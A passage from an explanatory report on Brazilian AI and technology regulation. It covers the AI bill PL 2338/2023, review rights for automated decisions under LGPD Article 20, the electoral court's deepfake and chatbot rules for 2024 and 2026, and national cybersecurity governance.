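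This was less favourable to the European model than the submission Perrone sent in 2022. There is no evidence of whether he changed his mind along with the institute.

Some of the alternatives in the ITS Rio report have since changed. Japan was its main example of a country that preferred sectoral rules to a dedicated AI law, but in May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed such a law, without penalties. Donald Trump revoked the Biden executive order that the institute had described as the main US framework for AI. The advice to wait for other countries' results is harder to follow when their policies change this quickly.

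Mendes and the legal scholar Beatriz Kira have argued that Brazil did not simply copy Europe. The bill's rights for every AI system, which Garrote traced to Brazilian legal habit, support their argument. ITS Rio's table of November 2024 also supports it, since only 13 of the 39 European obligations listed there had a Brazilian parallel. That figure is also rough, because the table pairs the European right to an explanation with Brazil's right to advance information and leaves Brazil's own right to an explanation unmatched. Even so, the evidence suggests that Brazil borrowed the graded structure and filled much of it with its own rules.

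Other Latin American countries are making similar choices. Pomares (2025), in *AI Governance in Latin America*, asked whether the region was heading for a new Brussels effect or its own approach. Chile is considering a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and provide sandboxes and help for smaller businesses, according to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, a summary of an International Bar Association analysis. ITS Rio planned to compare Chile's bill with Brazil's. Peru moved faster, passing an AI law in 2023 and updating it in 2025.

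The lawyers the association consulted thought the European model suited the region's existing data protection and cybersecurity law. They worried more that technical documentation, testing and incident reports could strain small companies and the regulators who have to read them. Brazil has the advantage of an established authority, the ANPD, but the bill would add a large new field to its work.

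### The bill in the Chamber

In the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur of the special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, according to Chambers. Under the constitution, only the executive can propose a law that creates administrative structures, but a senator had introduced the bill that would set up the SIA. The government therefore sent Congress a complementary bill in December 2025 to create the SIA, and the Chamber has to combine it with PL 2338/2023, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*. Iagê Zendron Miola, a director of the ANPD, supported the government's bill, according to MLex's *ANPD supports Brazilian government’s AI bill, outlines governance plans*.

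Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, postponed the vote in June 2026, saying that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A prior agreement would reduce the risk that senators undo the Chamber's changes when the bill returns to them. By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). That is the latest dated report of the bill's progress, so whether the Chamber voted on it between the elections and early December 2026 is unconfirmed.

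## Automated decisions, election deepfakes and cybersecurity

While PL 2338/2023 is pending in the Chamber, Brazil already has rules on automated decisions, campaign deepfakes and cybersecurity. Perrone appears to have co-written a study of automated decisions. He has no known published comments on the election rules or the national cybersecurity policy, although ITS Rio has published work on elections and cyberattacks.

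### A refused loan under Article 20

If a bank's software refuses a woman's loan application, Article 20 of the LGPD entitles her to ask for a review, provided the bank decided solely by automated processing of personal data and the decision affects her interests. Article 20, which Shana Schlottfeldt compares with its European equivalent, expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile.

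She can also ask what criteria and procedures the bank used. The bank must answer clearly but may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination but does not have to. An audit would not help her if the software had used an old salary figure, so she would have to rely on her separate LGPD right to correct inaccurate data.

The word "solely" causes the most difficulty. Paula Guedes and Sinuhe Cruz discuss a similar loan in their chapter of *Para além da proteção de dados* (Bentes, Bioni et al., 2023). If software sets the interest rate and grants or refuses the loan, the customer can ask for a review. If software calculates a credit score and a branch manager then decides, the law does not specify whether the customer can ask for a review of the score alone. Guedes and Cruz think the right could cover the automated part, and also the manager's part if he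 or she contributed little. Otherwise a bank could avoid Article 20 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

The European Union's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Brazilian courts do not have to follow that ruling.

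The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Brazil allows such decisions but gives people a right to have them reviewed afterwards. This right is broader than the EU's protection in one respect, because it applies whenever a decision affects someone's interests, whatever legal ground the company had for using the data. Juliano Maranhão of the University of São Paulo and a co-author also consider Brazil's approach distinct, citing the right of review and the LGPD's criteria for building protection into a system's design.

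### How the law lost its human reviewer

When Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, Article 20 required a "natural person" to carry out reviews of automated decisions. President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional measure that December. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review in a more flexible form, letting the ANPD adjust the duty to a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the new paragraph, and Congress let the veto stand. *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas* (Sardinha, 2022) examines how the veto affected the rights of review and explanation.

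In Bolsonaro's official reasons, the government argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit.

The bank can therefore answer the woman's request with another program, or run the first one again. That may be enough if the refusal came from a wrong figure that the bank has since corrected. It helps much less if she is a freelance translator with steady clients and the model penalises irregular incomes, because the same model will probably refuse her again. A person could look at her contracts. But a reviewer who sees only the score and has two minutes per case would probably confirm the refusal, so restoring the words "natural person" would not be enough by itself.

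Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, argue for a compromise in which the degree of human involvement can vary with how transparent a system is and how much its decisions affect people. A refused mortgage would call for more human attention than a film recommendation. PL 2338/2023 would go further than current law by letting people ask for human supervision of high-risk decisions.

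The refused borrower also has rights under older credit law. The 2011 statute on credit histories lets people in the registry ask lenders to review fully automated decisions. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional cases, has ruled that companies may use credit scores without consent, but that consumers can ask what personal information was used and where it came from. These existing rights support the case for looking at current law before writing new rules, although an ordinary borrower may find three overlapping rights hard to use.

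The ANPD could resolve several of these questions by regulation. ANPD (2025) lists AI, and Article 20 in particular, as item 7 of its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. Its technical note compiles public submissions on the subject. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (Furtado, 2025) gives the note's publication date as 15 May 2025. The note was a step towards rules and did not change anyone's rights. It is unconfirmed whether the ANPD has since issued binding rules on Article 20.

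### Perrone's work on explanation

Perrone's contribution on automated decisions compares how different jurisdictions regulate them. Melo and Roncatto (2021), in *Direito à explicação das decisões automatizadas*, cite a 2020 work by "Souza; Perrone; Magrani", which appears to be a chapter on the right to explanation by Carlos Affonso Souza, Perrone and Eduardo Magrani in a Brazilian treatise on data protection. Melo and Roncatto rely on it for the point that European law allows automated decisions only as an exception, and for examples of how national legislators handled them.

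Germany made an exception for insurance. France barred automated and semi-automated decisions from court judgments that concern someone's personality, and limited their use in administrative appeals. The United Kingdom set out a three-step procedure in which the organisation notifies the person, the person makes a request, and the organisation explains what it did in response and the result.

The British procedure shows a weakness in Article 20, which does not expressly require notification. The woman who was refused a loan may not know that software made the decision, and so may not know that she can ask for a review. Britain rewrote its rules in 2025, but the point about notification still applies to Brazil. The passages that Melo and Roncatto cite describe foreign law and do not show whether Perrone wanted Brazil to adopt the British steps or bring back the human reviewer.

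Melo and Roncatto also review a dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that it entitles people only to general information about how a system works, because its only explicit reference to explaining a decision is in a recital, which is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information must be good enough for people to use their other rights, whatever the law calls it.

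A general answer might list income, debts and payment history as factors the bank considers, while a specific one might identify two late payments in March as the reason for the refusal, which the borrower could then dispute. Melo and Roncatto conclude that both European and Brazilian law contain a right to explanation, based mainly on the principle of transparency. The wording of Brazil's Article 20 supports their conclusion because it refers to the criteria and procedures used "for the automated decision". Trade secrecy is still the main obstacle.

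### The 2024 rules on AI in campaigns

The TSE approved Resolution 23.732 on 27 February 2024, before the municipal elections that October. The resolution amended the court's existing rules on campaign material and addressed AI in three ways.

- **Deepfakes:** The court banned synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person has agreed.
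- **Labels:** Other AI-made campaign content must carry a prominent notice that someone fabricated or altered it, and with what technology. Routine improvements to picture or sound quality are exempt.
- **Chatbots:** Campaigns must disclose when voters are dealing with a chatbot or avatar, and must not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

The court also made platforms responsible if they failed to remove certain kinds of content, including disinformation and hate speech, as Hanzen (2024) reported before the campaign. Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, warned that candidates who used AI against opponents could lose the right to run or, if elected, their office, according to Reuters' *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*.

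The weakest part of the resolution is the boundary between banned and labelled content. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the electoral law specialists Alexandre Basílio Coura, Karine Borges de Liz and Kelvin Emmanoel Gomes argue that it treats similar material inconsistently. They were writing about the rules as they stood before the 2026 elections. People used to make deepfakes by altering a real recording with software. Generative AI can now produce the same result without any original video, so a distinction between deepfakes and other synthetic content no longer matches how people make them.

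In Salvador, for example, mayoral candidate Bruno Reis shared AI-manipulated footage of himself dancing to his campaign song in different places. The video hardly deceived anyone about his views, but it altered a real person's image to help a candidate, and his consent made no difference under the resolution. A strict judge could therefore have treated it as a banned deepfake, while a more lenient judge might have required only a label.

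### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tested several ways of finding electoral deepfakes. In *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024), the two groups warned that the spread of deepfakes would be hard to measure.

The lab then monitored the elections for six months. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) counted 78 items about local candidates that were confirmed or alleged to be synthetic. The items included images, audio and video on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and WhatsApp.

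That is a small number for elections held in more than 5,500 municipalities. The count may be too high, because a candidate caught on a genuine recording has reason to claim it is fake, or too low, because researchers cannot see most private messages. It is also a poor measure of reach, since one convincing recording in a town's WhatsApp groups could matter more than dozens of clumsy images.

Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024), a study of the first round, also found that people had trouble identifying AI in voice messages on messaging apps. Campaigns with little money used AI widely to write jingles and help produce other material. Members of the public made deepfakes, which had a relatively limited effect.

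The same study found "deepnudes", fake sexual images, of women candidates in several municipalities. Even if deepfakes were few overall, these candidates may face the images long after the vote. Electoral penalties also work poorly against an anonymous user with no candidacy to lose. Law 15.123, enacted in April 2025, applies outside campaigns as well and increased the criminal penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

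International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) compared Brazil with Mexico, which also held elections in 2024. It described the use of AI to mislead and engage voters in the two elections as uneven but growing, and generative AI's role in elections as still limited.

None of this is good evidence that the TSE's ban worked. The studies had no similar Brazilian election without the ban to compare against, and Mexico had no equivalent national ban but did not see a flood of deepfakes either. Cheap tools were still new, and many local campaigns may not have needed them. The ban may still have helped by giving judges a clear reason to order removal and making professional campaigns more careful. The available counts are not enough to separate these effects.

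### The rules for 2026

The TSE tightened its rules in early March 2026, before the October general elections. According to The Rio Times (2026), the judges voted unanimously to keep the deepfake ban and compulsory labels, prohibit AI tools from recommending candidates to voters, and ban all synthetic campaign content close to election day.

The ban on recommendations addressed a gap in the earlier rules, which dealt mostly with what campaigns produced. The duty to disclose campaign chatbots did not protect voters who asked an ordinary chatbot for help. Data Privacy Brasil had found in 2024 that AI products from Google and Meta sometimes gave wrong information.

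It may be hard to decide what counts as a recommendation. A chatbot that answers "vote for her" clearly makes one. If a voter lists five priorities and asks which candidate's programme matches them best, an accurate summary may have nearly the same effect. ITS Rio published a guide to the 2026 elections for journalists that includes a section on using language models to analyse candidates' programmes. This is reasonable for a reporter who checks the result, but it is very close to what the TSE wanted to stop the software from doing for voters. Perrone is not known to have contributed to the guide.

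Experts who spoke to The Rio Times praised the ambition of the rules but saw gaps in how they dealt with AI developers, private messaging and penalties. The blackout in the last days before a vote makes sense because a fake recording released then leaves little time for a correction. But it is harder to enforce in private messaging, because a court can order a platform to take down a public post much more easily than it can find a voice message in thousands of family groups.

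The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* was more critical of Brazil's progress, but noted that people were mostly using AI imagery to make memes. A broad deepfake ban is hard to apply to memes. A picture of Lula and Bolsonaro in an absurd situation may be obvious satire, but a rule that does not depend on deception gives judges little help in distinguishing it from a harmful fake.

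Brazil held the first round of its general election on 4 October 2026, with votes for president, governors, senators and deputies. It was the country's first such election since generative AI came into mass use. No count of synthetic content comparable to DFRLab's is known for that vote, so the effect of the March rules is unconfirmed.

### Who coordinates cybersecurity

Brazil's rules on cybersecurity are less direct. On 26 December 2023 the government issued a decree creating the National Cybersecurity Policy (PNCiber) and a committee, CNCiber, to oversee it. In 2022 the federal audit court had listed information security and cybersecurity among the high-risk weaknesses in the public administration.

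The president's Institutional Security Office (GSI) chairs CNCiber and coordinates the policy. The committee has members from government, universities, civil society and business, according to the Brazilian government's *Brazilian Cybersecurity Strategy (E-Ciber) 2025* (2025). CNCiber drafted the proposal for that strategy, which the government adopted by decree in August 2025. A national plan, P-Ciber, is meant to turn the strategy into specific actions.

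The strategy has four parts:

- protecting citizens and making them more aware of risks;
- making essential services and critical infrastructure more secure and resilient;
- cooperation between public and private bodies;
- national sovereignty and governance.

A CyberBRICS booklet (2025) treats the parts as essential to "digital sovereignty", a country's control over its own technology. It recommends minimum security standards, continuous training and investment in Brazilian software and algorithms. Improving security can conflict with favoring Brazilian technology, since a hospital that needs protection this year may be safer with an established foreign product than with a Brazilian one still in development.

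Perrone's views on how Brazil should govern cybersecurity are unknown. Ronaldo Lemos wrote the pieces on cyberattacks in an English-language list of ITS Rio articles, including one on the attack against the Ministry of Health. In 2019, the institute and EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, organised consultations between Brazil and the EU. Both sides accepted that international law applies in cyberspace but still had to work out how. Perrone trained in international law, but there is no evidence of what part, if any, he played in the consultations.

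His closest known remark, on his Datasphere fellowship page, is about data in general: "behind everything people do, there is a layer of data flows". That is a reason to treat security as a concern for the whole economy, but not to favour any particular authority. CNCiber's mix of members resembles that of the Internet Steering Committee, one of the models in the 2022 submission. But the submission was about AI, so it is weak evidence of what Perrone would want for cybersecurity.

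The main criticism of the current arrangement is that CNCiber can advise and propose but cannot inspect or fine companies. Suppose criminals lock a private hospital's computers and copy its patient records. The hospital must report a serious breach of personal data to the ANPD, normally within three working days. The ANPD can investigate how the hospital protected the data, but it isn't responsible for getting the operating theatres working again. If the same attack also reaches a bank and a telephone company, the Central Bank and the telecommunications regulator become involved, each under its own rules.

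CyberBRICS's *Governança e regulação da cibersegurança no Brasil* (2025) argues that poor mechanisms for communication, coordination and cooperation could greatly weaken efforts to prevent and reduce cyber risks. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Hearing highlights industry calls for Brazilian national digital security agency* reported that industry representatives called for such an agency at a hearing of a congressional subcommittee on cyber defence. The same article put Brazil's share of cyber incidents in Latin America and the Caribbean at 42% in the first half of 2023. Brazil is also the region's largest country, so that share alone does not show that its defences are worse than its neighbours'.

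GSI had included an agency in an early draft of the policy, but the government left it out of the 2023 decree. An agency could set common standards and give companies one place to report attacks. It would also cost money, and it could become one more authority for the hospital to call unless Congress specified when its decisions override those of the other regulators.

Its place in government would matter too. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced much of Brazil's cyber capacity to the armed forces, which expanded their role before the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. It considered the country's cyber defences among the best in Latin America. GSI also has close ties to the military and usually has a general in charge. Military experience helps against a hostile state, but most ransomware victims are civilian organisations, which may be slower to share details of an attack with a security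 office than with a civilian regulator.
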